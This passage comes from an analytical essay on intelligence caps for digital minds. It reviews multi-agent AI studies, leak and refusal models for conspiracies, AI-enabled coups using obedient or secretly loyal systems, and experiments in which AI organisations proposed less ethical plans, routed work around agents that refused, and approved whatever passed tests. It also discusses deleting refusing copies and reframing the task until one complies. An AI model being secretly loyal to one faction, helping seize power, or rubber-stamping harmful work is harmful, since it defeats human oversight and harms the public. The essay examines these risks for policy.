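The worst result came from PlanCraft, a test of planning based on the game Minecraft. The success rate fell from 56.8 percent for single agents to 17.0 percent for teams whose members worked separately, a relative drop of 70.0 percent. Every other kind of team also did at least 39 percent worse than single agents. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall. In a team, one member might research the recipe and another check the inventory, which everyone could already see,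 leaving only the third to do useful work.

Across all six kinds of work, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 percent. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. On a test of repairing software, single agents averaged 52 percent, and all four kinds of team scored slightly lower.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams without any central checking amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures come from the agents' work logs and measure how much extra work coordination failures caused. Teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The unchecked teams were also an unusually weak kind of group, because a program joined the members' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. The result is good evidence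 for having a coordinator, but it doesn't show that groups in general make 17 times as many mistakes.

Equal steps do not guarantee equal computation, because an agent can write a lot or a little at each step. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead held equal the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that models write while thinking. On questions that required chaining together several facts, a single agent did as well as the team or better across five kinds of team and three families of models, unless it had trouble using the information it was given.

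*PACE* (2026) attributes the difference between the two sets of results to the kind of task and to what the researchers held equal. It also breaks down Tran and Kiela's results by budget. With only 100 thinking tokens, teams that debated their answers led by 7.7 percentage points, but that limit cut off all the agents' reasoning partway. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, single agents led by about 2 to 4 points.

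In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a firm staffed with copies. They trained a model to run as a small company, in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists. Every member is a copy of the same model. The members post to shared message boards, and each can read everything any other member has written or read. After training, a company with eight specialists scored 37.0 percent on a test of professional office work, against 21.4 percent for one agent. On olympiad-level mathematical proofs, one agent scored 23.8 percent, a company with eight specialists scored 39.0 percent, and a company with four scored 45.2 percent.

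Zarov and colleagues then made a single agent keep working until it had written as much as the whole company. On the tests where the company had beaten the single agent, this recovered about four fifths of the gain but took about three times as long as the company had, for example 132 minutes per proof problem instead of 48. The company's main advantage was therefore speed. One member with enough time could already reach most of the extra ability, so a law that aimed to prevent such ability would have to limit thinking time as well as intelligence.

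They also had eight copies work alone and another copy pick the best answer. On average, this did almost as well as the company. It beat the company at finding obscure facts online, where one of eight attempts often succeeds and the right answer is easy to recognise. The company led by 11.8 points on office work, which has to be divided up and put back together.

Copies of a model did not form a good company without training. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same arrangement, each did worse than it had alone on 12 of 16 tests. Emulations might have less trouble working together, because the people they came from would already know how to work in an organisation.

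### Weaker members against a stronger individual

Most of these studies compare a team with one of its own members. Only a few results bear on whether a team can beat an individual better than all of its members, which is what someone trying to get around an individual cap needs to know.

Zarov and colleagues report scores for their own model, Avalon-M1-Mini, and for Inkling Small, a larger model that learned partly from a stronger one. When each model worked alone, Avalon scored lower than Inkling Small on 11 of 18 tests. With eight specialists, Avalon scored higher on seven of those 11, although its lead on five of those seven was only about one to three points.

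| Test | Avalon alone | Avalon with eight specialists | Inkling Small alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 28.5% |
| Office work | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.8% |
| Research reports | 50.5% | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Finding facts online | 19.3% | 28.0% | 33.8% |
| Repairing software | 27.5% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 58.4% |

Three of the four tests on which the company stayed behind involve programming, and on two of those the company did worse than one Avalon agent working alone. More copies would probably not close a gap that widens as the group grows. The comparison is also fairly mild, since Inkling Small is not vastly more capable than Avalon, and it provides no evidence about the gap between a gifted human and a superintelligence.

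The financial task in Kim and colleagues' experiments gave a similar result to the proofs and office work. Google's models scored 28.0 percent on average when working alone, and OpenAI's scored 46.5 percent. Teams of Google's models with a coordinator scored 74.0 percent, higher than OpenAI's models working alone.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of a coordinator and a few specialised assistants on work that needs tools, such as looking up facts and solving mathematical problems. Teams of small models could beat much larger single models, even when those models had the same kind of tools. The teams' results depended more on the coordinator's ability than on the assistants'.

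If that last finding also held for digital persons, a firm of capped minds would gain most by putting one uncapped mind in charge. A regulator who exempted a few executives or lead scientists might then undo much of the cap's effect. A cap with no exemptions would limit the coordinator too.

A group's ability would be hard to predict by testing its members one at a time. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compares teams built from eight different language models on 25 wildfire-response tasks. Two smaller models, Gemma-4-it and Qwen-3.6, formed the best teams, beating teams of larger models such as ChatGPT-5.4, which do very well on popular tests of coding and mathematics. The choice of model made a significant difference, so members' ability mattered, but general test scores did not measure the abilities that made models useful to a team.

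Adding more agents may also help very little if each one is below some level of ability. Li, Gu and Cai (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that teams of identical agents work well only if the underlying model is capable enough, and that returns diminish as the team grows. A very low cap might therefore hold back groups as well. This is little use as a policy, because a cap anywhere near the human level would leave digital persons at least as able as the people who run companies and laboratories today.

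### Hundreds of agents and more computation

Since a cap rules out a more intelligent mind, an employer with cheap hardware might accept a very inefficient group. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by fixing the time at six hours and letting total computation grow with the number of agents.

In one benchmark, AI agents had to rebuild large pieces of software from scratch without internet access. Each agent read what the others were doing, announced a piece it would take on, tested its results and merged them into the shared program, with no manager assigning the work. On the five hardest tasks, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 percent with one agent to 20.7 percent with eight, 26.5 percent with 32, and 28.8 percent with 128.

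Zhan and colleagues tested groups of up to 1,024 agents on one of these tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc. One agent passed 33.9 percent of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9 percent, and 1,024 agents passed 55.1 percent. Each doubling of the group added an average of about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 points after that.

The agents also organised themselves more elaborately in larger groups. With 128 agents, some chose reviewers according to their past experience and reused procedures that had worked. With 1,024, several specialised in integrating other agents' work, and agents with the same expertise could take over when one of them failed. That identical copies took on different roles is some evidence against the worry that copies would all do the same thing, although it doesn't show that they could develop really different ideas.

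Nobody has tested how much of this a single agent could do with enough time. A thousand agents working for six hours do about eight months of work in total, but the single agent in the experiment stopped after six hours. All the runs also used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't show whether a single stronger model would have beaten the thousand copies.

Other large groups did no better than smaller ones. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that output quality stayed at about 0.95 as groups grew from eight agents to 64. In a second series, it stayed at about 0.96 from 64 agents to 256, and around 45 percent of the agents in the largest group chose to do nothing. Quality probably stayed flat because even the smaller groups scored close to the maximum. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* gives a method for estimating from a small trial whether more agents will add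 independent evidence or the group has already reached its limit.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) found that token use per agent on web development tasks was lowest in groups of about eight. This doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because total token use kept rising as the groups grew and the measure doesn't cover the quality of the product.

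These results contradict each other less than they seem to. When a team shares a fixed amount of computation, each member can do less thinking and messages use up some of the computation, so the team wins mainly on work that divides well. When each new agent brings its own computing power, the group can tolerate duplicated work and long discussions as long as some members make progress. The studies that let computation grow with the group are more relevant to a cap, because they measure how much groups can achieve if somebody pays for it, rather than how efficiently groups use a fixed amount.

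The other important difference is how easily a group can check its work. An agent that rebuilds software can run the program and see what fails, so the group can keep the good pieces and discard the rest. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI runs with similar advantages. One translated about 500,000 lines of code between programming languages in less than two weeks. Another found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security holes in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. When a group can't easily tell good answers from bad ones, extra attempts may mostly produce more candidates to choose between.

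### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most impressive achievement of a group of AI agents so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The group had both advantages, a huge amount of computation and a result that a computer could check. Mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

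OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others on September 1. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.

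The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents had worked for the whole 88 hours, they would have done about a century of work. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof, then helped verify it by spending 17 hours putting it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

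The group included people as well as agents, because OpenAI's staff helped manage the project. They chose which problem deserved more effort, encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, used the company's coding tool Codex to collect the best findings from each group, and passed these on to the others. They also moved the agents to a better version of the model when one became available partway through.

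The proof doesn't establish that a large number of agents can replace individual ability. OpenAI used both an enormous group and an internal model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the success. OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt with a single agent or with 10,000 copies of a weaker model. The experiment with weaker models would matter most for a cap.

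The available hints are mixed. OpenAI started the project partly because its new model had performed so much better than earlier ones, and it upgraded the agents as soon as it could, which suggests it thought individual ability was important. The Euler result needed only about a hundredth as many agents. On the other hand, OpenAI put thousands more agents on the harder problem, and one agent, however capable, would probably have taken far longer to explore as many approaches.

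According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's team also relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians outside the group, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. So did a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. While most specialists were using computer simulations to look for a breakdown, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had made this work for the Euler equations, but only with an outside force that was not smooth. Both AI-assisted teams appear to have completed the remaining step, making the force smooth.

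Two people proposed an unusual approach and a very large group developed it, which fits the pattern that Wu, Wang and Evans found in scientific papers. One case can't confirm the pattern, and OpenAI's agents may have contributed important ideas of their own. But anyone who cites the proof to show what a group can do without an exceptional individual has to explain how much the group would have achieved without Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work.

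The dispute over credit makes the group's contribution harder to judge. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI, and announced their result on the Euler equations about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to that work and benefited from it. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. It accepts that the pair were first to prove their version of the Euler result. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) describes a wider worry about whether researchers can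 safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so even if all its claims are correct, its agents did not start from nothing. Such a rumour contains no mathematics, but it can make a large and expensive search seem worth trying.

Cost may not limit such groups for long. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes work at several million dollars, which few individuals could pay. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a run that cost $4 million in 2026 would cost about $4,000 in 2031, and a person could then afford a group of 10,000 agents as capable as OpenAI's. If the law capped each agent below that level, the person could still buy a much larger group of weaker agents, but nobody knows whether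 any number of them would have found the proof.

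## Whether a group is safer than an equally capable individual

Even if a large enough group of capped minds could do everything that one uncapped mind could, an individual cap would still be useful if the group were less likely to do harm. People who would cap only individuals can argue that firms are less likely to do harm because employees may refuse to help with a serious crime or may reveal it to outsiders.

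How much the possibility of refusal protects anyone depends on whose refusal would stop the crime. Suppose an organisation has ten members who decide independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of refusing to take part in a particular crime. If the crime needs all ten, at least one will refuse and stop it 97 percent of the time ($1-0.7^{10}$). If it needs only one particular member, that member's refusal will stop it 30 percent of the time. But if the organisation can give the job to anyone who is willing, the crime is stopped only when all ten refuse, which happens about once in 170,000 cases ($0.3^{10}$). The same ten members can therefore be much safer than one individual or much more dangerous. If they are copies who always decide alike, the chance that refusal stops the crime is 30 percent in all three cases.

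### Keeping a secret

Leaks are easier to put numbers on than refusals. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long a group can keep a secret, in order to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have come to light long ago. In the model, each member has the same small chance $p$ of revealing the secret in any year, on purpose or by accident, and one leak is enough to expose the group. To find the chance that a secret shared by $N$ people gets out within $t$ years, work out the chance that at least one of them leaks it in a single year, and treat that as a steady rate:

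$$L = 1-e^{-t\,(1-(1-p)^N)}.$$

Grimes estimated $p$ from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it came out. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), with up to 30,000 people over six years. The second was the US Public Health Service's withholding of treatment from Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama, which he counted as 6,700 people over 25 years. The third was misleading forensic evidence from the FBI, with 500 people over six years. These give leak rates of 4.09, 4.20 and 245 in a million per person per year, and he used the lowest.

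If $p$ is about 4 in a million, a group of 5,000 people has about a 10 percent chance of leaking a secret within five years. To keep the risk below 5 percent, the group could have about 2,500 members for five years, but only 125 for a century. These results depend heavily on $p$. At the FBI's rate, the same 5,000 people would have about a 97 percent chance of leaking the secret within five years.

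The chance of a leak depends as much on how long a group must keep its secret as on how many members it has. Even a group of 5,000 that needs only six months of secrecy, perhaps to prepare a coup, would have about a 1 percent chance of a leak at the lower rate. Leaks are therefore a better check on wrongs that go on for decades than on those that take only months.

### Problems with the leak model

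Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are far too few and that the group sizes are guesses. The figure for PRISM counts everyone at the NSA, although perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the programme. If 300 people knew, the estimated leak rate would be a hundred times higher, and at that rate a secret shared by 5,000 people would almost certainly leak within five years.

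Other problems bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did. If there are many of those, people are better at keeping secrets than the model implies. Hagen also objects to counting Tuskegee only from 1947, after penicillin had become a cure, because the doctors had been deceiving their patients since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate to about 2.6 in a million, and the five-year risk for 5,000 people to about 6 percent.

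The original equations were also wrong for groups that shrink as members die, because they allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this without changing the results for groups of constant size. The formula is still unsuitable for very large groups, since it never gives more than a 63 percent chance of a leak in the first year, however many people know.

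Robbins accepts the broad conclusion that a large group is very unlikely to keep a secret. But the argument is weak when applied to small groups. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that it cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never has to recruit anyone.

A leak may also fail to stop anything. An AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised concerns. According to Hagen, little happened until Edward Snowden produced proof in 2013, and meanwhile the government prosecuted Drake. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic work, lost his job, and waited years for vindication. These people acted on their consciences, but they also needed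 evidence and somebody outside who would listen.

Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers belonged to the conspiracy he exposed. Each worked for the same institution as the conspirators and discovered what they were doing. Dentith means this as a criticism of the model, but it also suggests that the best check on a human organisation may be the employees who never agreed to the wrongdoing.

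### Members who share one conscience

A copy group might have no such employees. If every job in a firm goes to a copy of the same person, and the employer replaces the copies before their values drift, anyone who accidentally discovers the secret will have much the same values as the people keeping it.

The leak model assumes that members act independently, and Grimes's follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, states this assumption explicitly, but copies of a digital mind would not act independently. If 5,000 copies always made the same decision about whether to blow the whistle, they would do so no more often than one person would. At a rate of 4 in a million a year, that is about once in 49,000 five-year periods.

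Accidental leaks are different, because even identical people can be in different places and make different mistakes. Suppose half of all leaks are accidental and each copy causes them independently. If uniform loyalty prevented whistleblowing and other deliberate leaks, but not accidents such as careless emails, the 5,000 copies would have about a 5 percent chance of a leak over five years, instead of 10 percent.

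A group of copies could also be safer because its members share a conscience. If the person they were copied from would never take part in a massacre, an employer could not find one willing copy among a million, whereas it could probably find some willing people among a million strangers. A country might staff its police with copies of somebody known for refusing illegal orders, but a would-be dictator would choose somebody more obedient.

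### Seizing power without human help

Refusal matters most when someone tries to take over a country, because a coup requires the help of soldiers, officials and technicians. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails even if nobody leaks the plan.

AI workers could remove the check that comes from needing other people's help. If AI systems operated the drones, ran the ministries and monitored communications, a few people might be able to seize power without persuading thousands of others to help. This could happen even if the systems did not seek power themselves, as long as they obeyed whoever was in charge.

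AI could enable a coup in several ways. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems that openly follow the leader's orders. Somebody at an AI company might train systems to be secretly loyal to them, then sell those systems to an unsuspecting army. Or a small group might have sole access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan the coup and break into the military's computers.

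In the leak model, reducing the number of people who know from 5,000 to ten lowers the chance of a leak over five years from about 10 percent to 0.02 percent. But the plotters would take on a new risk, because they would have to trust the AI systems as completely as earlier plotters trusted their soldiers, with few people left to notice if the systems were pursuing goals of their own.

Capping individual minds would do little to prevent this, since most of the work needs only ordinary intelligence. It would help more to make the AI systems refuse illegal orders, to require several people to approve any change in whom the systems obey, and to let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties.

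Human groups are harder to misuse because their members can refuse to take part, and emulations could preserve more of this check than obedient AI systems would, because they are copied from people who had consciences. An army of emulations of 10,000 different people, each free to refuse, might be about as hard to misuse as a human army, but an army of copies of one soldier would lose that protection.

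### Firms that did serious harm

Human employees have not stopped firms from doing a great deal of harm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) lists some of the largest recent cases that US federal agencies brought. Volkswagen had to spend up to $14.7 billion after allegations that it cheated on emissions tests and deceived its customers. The drug company GSK paid $3 billion after promoting medicines for unapproved uses and failing to report safety data. Wells Fargo paid $3 billion over accounts its staff opened without customers' permission, and the lender Countrywide paid $335 million over charges that it discriminated against minority borrowers.

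The settlements don't show what the employees thought, but firms of this size must have employed many people with ordinary consciences. Some may have objected without effect, and others may have seen too little of the scheme to know that it was wrong. People can also know the facts of a wrong and still approve of it. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, and Hagen thinks that many of them, perhaps most, kept believing that the study was justified.

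These cases are also a biased sample, because a scheme that employees stop early never leads to a fine. Employees may also be much more willing to refuse to take part in a murder than to refuse a misleading sales target. The cases show that a group with thousands of human members can still do serious harm, but an equally capable individual might have done worse.

### The same AI model alone and in an organisation

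Experiments with AI agents can address the question more directly, because researchers can give the same model the same job both alone and as a group. Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, did this with 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer conflicted with ethical behaviour. They used Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI.

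In ten of the tasks, each based on one of the federal cases, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. Managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the final version. For comparison, a single agent had to imagine a discussion among the same roles before writing its own proposal. AI graders scored the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, using criteria from the published constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. They scored business value separately.

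With Opus 4.1, the single agent scored an average of 2.92 points higher on ethics than the organisation. This was partly because the single agent refused more often, and refusals received close to the top score. But when Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals, the single agent was still 2.27 points ahead. On a plan to increase a social media company's growth, for example, the single agent scored 6.53 and the organisation scored 3.41.

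One client was a bank that earned the most from poorer and minority customers who kept extending their loans and paying late fees. A single agent refused to help target them and suggested products that would improve customers' finances. It scored 7 for ethics but 2 for business. An organisation proposed seeking new borrowers in postcodes where households earned less than $45,000, and keeping records that would help the bank defend itself against regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

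The other two tasks were to write software, which was scored on what it did. One system recommended news articles from a data set in which false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. On average, the systems built by Opus 4.1's organisations recommended more false stories and missed more cases of sepsis than those built by its single agents, but they also got more views and spent less.

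### How the organisations went wrong

Shen and colleagues trace much of this to the way organisations divide work. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles also raised concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue or searching the web, did their part without considering the ethics. In one news team, an agent wrote that the system should minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most misleading articles first. Of that system's top 50 recommendations, 88 percent were false, compared with 20 percent for the single agent's system. This seems to have been a mistake rather than a choice, but readers would have received the false stories either way.

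The organisations also worked around members who objected. When an agent refused to contribute to a proposal, the others stopped emailing it and passed their work to agents still taking part. The agent that assembled the final version was therefore less likely to see a refusal. As in the dangerous arrangement from the ten-person example, the job went to whoever was willing.

Some agents objected more mildly, adding a caveat to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. Reviewers in the software teams often ran the existing tests and approved whatever passed. One reviewer had written a fairly balanced ranking method itself, yet approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make all the agents less careful, because each assumes another will handle the ethics.

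*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) also studies this diffusion of responsibility, and cites work by Naumov and Tao which found that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent it. An agent that clearly decides can't blame the others, but the outcome then depends on its conscience alone, as it would with a powerful individual. Letting any member halt the work would keep more consciences involved, but a firm that allowed this would get very little done.

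### How far the result extends

AI graders might prefer cautious language, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals from Opus 4.1. The raters did not know whether a single agent or an organisation had written each one, and judged what would happen if somebody carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with the AI graders' 0.85 and 0.42 for the same proposals. The raters clearly saw the same difference, although they were members of the public, not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal.

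The gap between individual agents and teams varied by model. Sonnet 4's was about as large as Opus 4.1's. With Opus 4.5, the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the consultancy tasks, and it almost disappeared in the sepsis task as well. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap stayed the same size.

The OpenAI models showed no general gap between single agents and organisations. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both settings, so its score had little room to fall when it worked in an organisation. Its single agents did better than its organisations in a few scenarios when the graders used criteria from OpenAI's published guidelines. GPT-5-mini's organisations often failed at basic co-ordination, such as sending emails in the right format. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

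Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with three to 16 agents and several kinds of hierarchy. With Opus 4.1, neither the number of agents nor the hierarchy changed the scores much. The agents' instructions mattered more. Adding even a few agents told to ignore ethics made an otherwise well-meaning organisation behave worse, without a matching gain in business value.

The organisations of Opus 4.1 did better at the business task than the single agent, so the experiment does not compare a group with an equally capable individual. Part of that lead came from the scoring, which marked proposals down for replacing the client's request with a more ethical one. A fairer test would compare an organisation of weaker agents with one stronger agent that could do the job equally well. The results for Opus 4.5 are weak evidence that the stronger agent might be safer, since Opus 4.5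 behaved at least as well as Opus 4.1, but Anthropic had also trained it differently.

Digital persons might resist these pressures better than the agents did. An emulation of an accountant would remember earlier scandals, might fear prison, and could take its concerns to a journalist or a court, whereas the agents in the consultancy could complain only to each other. But people also lose sight of the whole when they work on a small part of it, and a manager can leave an awkward colleague, human or digital, off an email.

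Copying would make objections even easier to get around. If an emulation refused an assignment, an employer could delete that copy and describe the job differently to a fresh one, which would not know that anyone had refused. Even if each new description had a 1 percent chance of persuading a copy, the employer would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding within 300 attempts. For refusal to be a check on such a firm, the law would have to protect copies who refuse from deletion and let them report the order to someone outside the firm.

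## Where one digital mind ends and a group begins

A law that protected copies who refuse orders would have to count each copy as a separate individual. An individual cap also can't be enforced without a rule for where one mind ends and the next begins. Biological humans are almost always easy to count, since nearly everyone has one brain in one skull. But digital minds could copy themselves, share parts and merge, and every rule for counting them gives strange results in some cases.

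Chatbots already pose a mild form of the problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability for AI agents, asks whether a swarm of seventeen instances of the AI model Claude is one agent or seventeen. It proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. But a copy of an agent may include only the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or its standing instructions too, or the whole conversation so far. It may therefore share all of the original's bundle or just part of it.

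*Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several candidates for the individual behind a chat. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate, partly because it stays the same while a conversation changes. Hardware isn't a suitable candidate either, because no single machine corresponds to one conversation. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller 2025) adds that chips often interweave the calculations for many chats. Chalmers prefers a "thread" that continues even if software hands the conversation to a different model. *Where is the Mind?* argues instead that each model's part in the conversation is a separate individual, so one chat could involve several minds.

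An emulation would be easier to track as one mind than a chatbot because it would have one continuous memory, at least until it copied itself or merged with another mind.

### How minds could merge

Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. When surgeons cut them, each half seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and attention. In one case, researchers separately asked each half of a boy's brain what job he wanted, and one answered racing driver while the other answered draughtsman.

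In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine the reverse of this operation. If engineers made enough artificial connections between two brains, their minds might become one, with access to both sets of memories. They guess that this would take at least millions of connections. A 2006 implant they cite had 96 electrodes, about ten thousand times too few.

A direct link between brains would probably leave the merged mind with only one focus of attention, because a biological brain seems unable to support several. Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer an exocortex, a prosthetic extension of the brain that would work with it as smoothly as the brain's own parts work together. The brain and the device would have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which might take months or years. People could then link their exocortices. As a person's brain aged, the exocortex might also take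 over its functions one by one, until the person existed only as software.

An exocortex could also run several trains of thought at once and store what each one learned in a shared memory. Nothing like this exists today, and it is hard to say whether such a system would be one mind or several.

Emulations could merge their minds without surgery. If two emulations, Albert and Bob, ran on the same computer, a new connection between a neuron in Albert's brain and one in Bob's might be no different from a new connection within Albert's. The merged mind might still be insane, but emulations could test merging on copies of themselves first.

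Minds could merge to different degrees. A light link might only improve communication, while a full one would join memories and thought processes. Even a partial merger could help with problems that ordinary teams fail to solve. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist and a physicist whose fields have a connection that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. The two could find it by explaining their work to each other at length, but neither has reason to think it would be worthwhile. If they shared memories, they might see the connection almost at once.

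Strangers would have good reasons not to merge. Merging would expose their secrets, and an enemy might build a flawed mind to sabotage whoever merged with it. Strangers might also discover too late that their values differ. For example, two communists might merge to promote communism, then find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Copies of one person would have much less to fear because they already share their secrets and most of their values, so they would probably merge first.

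Split-brain evidence is less settled than this account implies. According to the *Discover* blogger Neuroskeptic, Yair Pinto and colleagues think cutting the fibres divides perception but leaves consciousness whole. UC Santa Barbara reports research suggesting that a section at the back of the bundle may be enough for unified consciousness. If so, merging two minds might take far fewer connections than the whole bundle contains.

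### Degrees of merging

*When Two Become One*, by Zohny and Savulescu, describes three couples at different points between separate and merged. "Connected companions" call and text each other like any modern couple. A "harmonized pair" can send each other some thoughts and feelings directly, but each partner keeps a separate identity. A "singular duo" has one psychology with a single set of beliefs and desires.

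Zohny and Savulescu list eight factors that help place a couple on this spectrum, including how much of each other's thinking the partners can access, how fast information passes between them, whether either can shut the other out, and whether they think of themselves as one. These factors can conflict. For example, two copies might exchange huge amounts of information while each could still disconnect. Nobody has worked out how to weigh the factors against each other.

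The nearest real example is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains connect at the thalamus. Each can report what the other's eyes see and move some of the other's limbs. Cochrane (2020) argues that they most likely share some experiences while remaining two people. If that is right, shared experience does not prove that two minds have become one.

*Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) covers larger groups. It sorts technologies by how directly they act on the brain and by how many directions information flows in. A group chat scores low on both. Software that combines the judgements of thousands of people acts on the brain indirectly, but information flows in many directions. Today's experimental links between two brains are direct, but information flows in few directions. "MacroMinds", which nobody has built, would let many brains send signals directly to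 one another. Some would remain collaborations, and others would create a new joint entity.

Members of such an entity may not know that they are part of it. In one experiment, researchers connected the brains of three monkeys to a marker that moved in three dimensions. Each monkey controlled only two of the dimensions, so none could do the task alone. Together they steered the marker to its target and earned a treat, although none of them knew that the others existed. A law that depended on whether digital persons intended to act as one would miss a group like this.

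Lyreskog and colleagues suggest a different test, though for assigning responsibility rather than for capping intelligence. Society has to treat a merged mind as one individual if nobody can untangle it, but may hold each person accountable if separate people can re-emerge. As a rule for a cap, this would have a large loophole. A thousand copies could merge reversibly, work as a single mind for years, and still count as a thousand people.

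### Why a firm can be one agent without being one mind

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have a well-known account of how an organisation can be an agent. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) explains that an agent is any system with three features. It has states that work like beliefs, representing how things are, and states that work like desires, representing how it would like things to be. It can also act on the world to pursue those desires in light of those beliefs. A well-organised company can meet this definition, but the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket don't meet it as a group.

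A company's beliefs can differ from those of its members. Suppose a firm will launch a drug only if it is both safe and affordable. One director thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but unsafe. Two of the three would vote against the launch. But if the firm's rules require a separate vote on each condition, both pass by two to one and the firm launches the drug, acting on a combination of beliefs that only one director holds.

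Acting together isn't enough to create a group agent. Two people can carry a piano downstairs without forming a new agent, because each person's own intentions explain everything that happens. The same might be true of a thousand copies of a digital mind who merely help each other.

Being one agent doesn't make a firm one conscious mind. In *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, Danaher and Petersen distinguish two kinds of unity, both of which come in degrees. A group has rational unity when its members share goals, beliefs and plans, and phenomenological unity when they share experiences. Companies can have a fair amount of rational unity but, on most views, no phenomenological unity.

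List's argument that firms lack consciousness relies on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system depend on each other. To measure this, divide the system into parts $A$ and $B$. Hold the present state of $A$ fixed, randomise $B$, and see how uncertain the next state of $A$ becomes. Then do the reverse, and add the two uncertainties:

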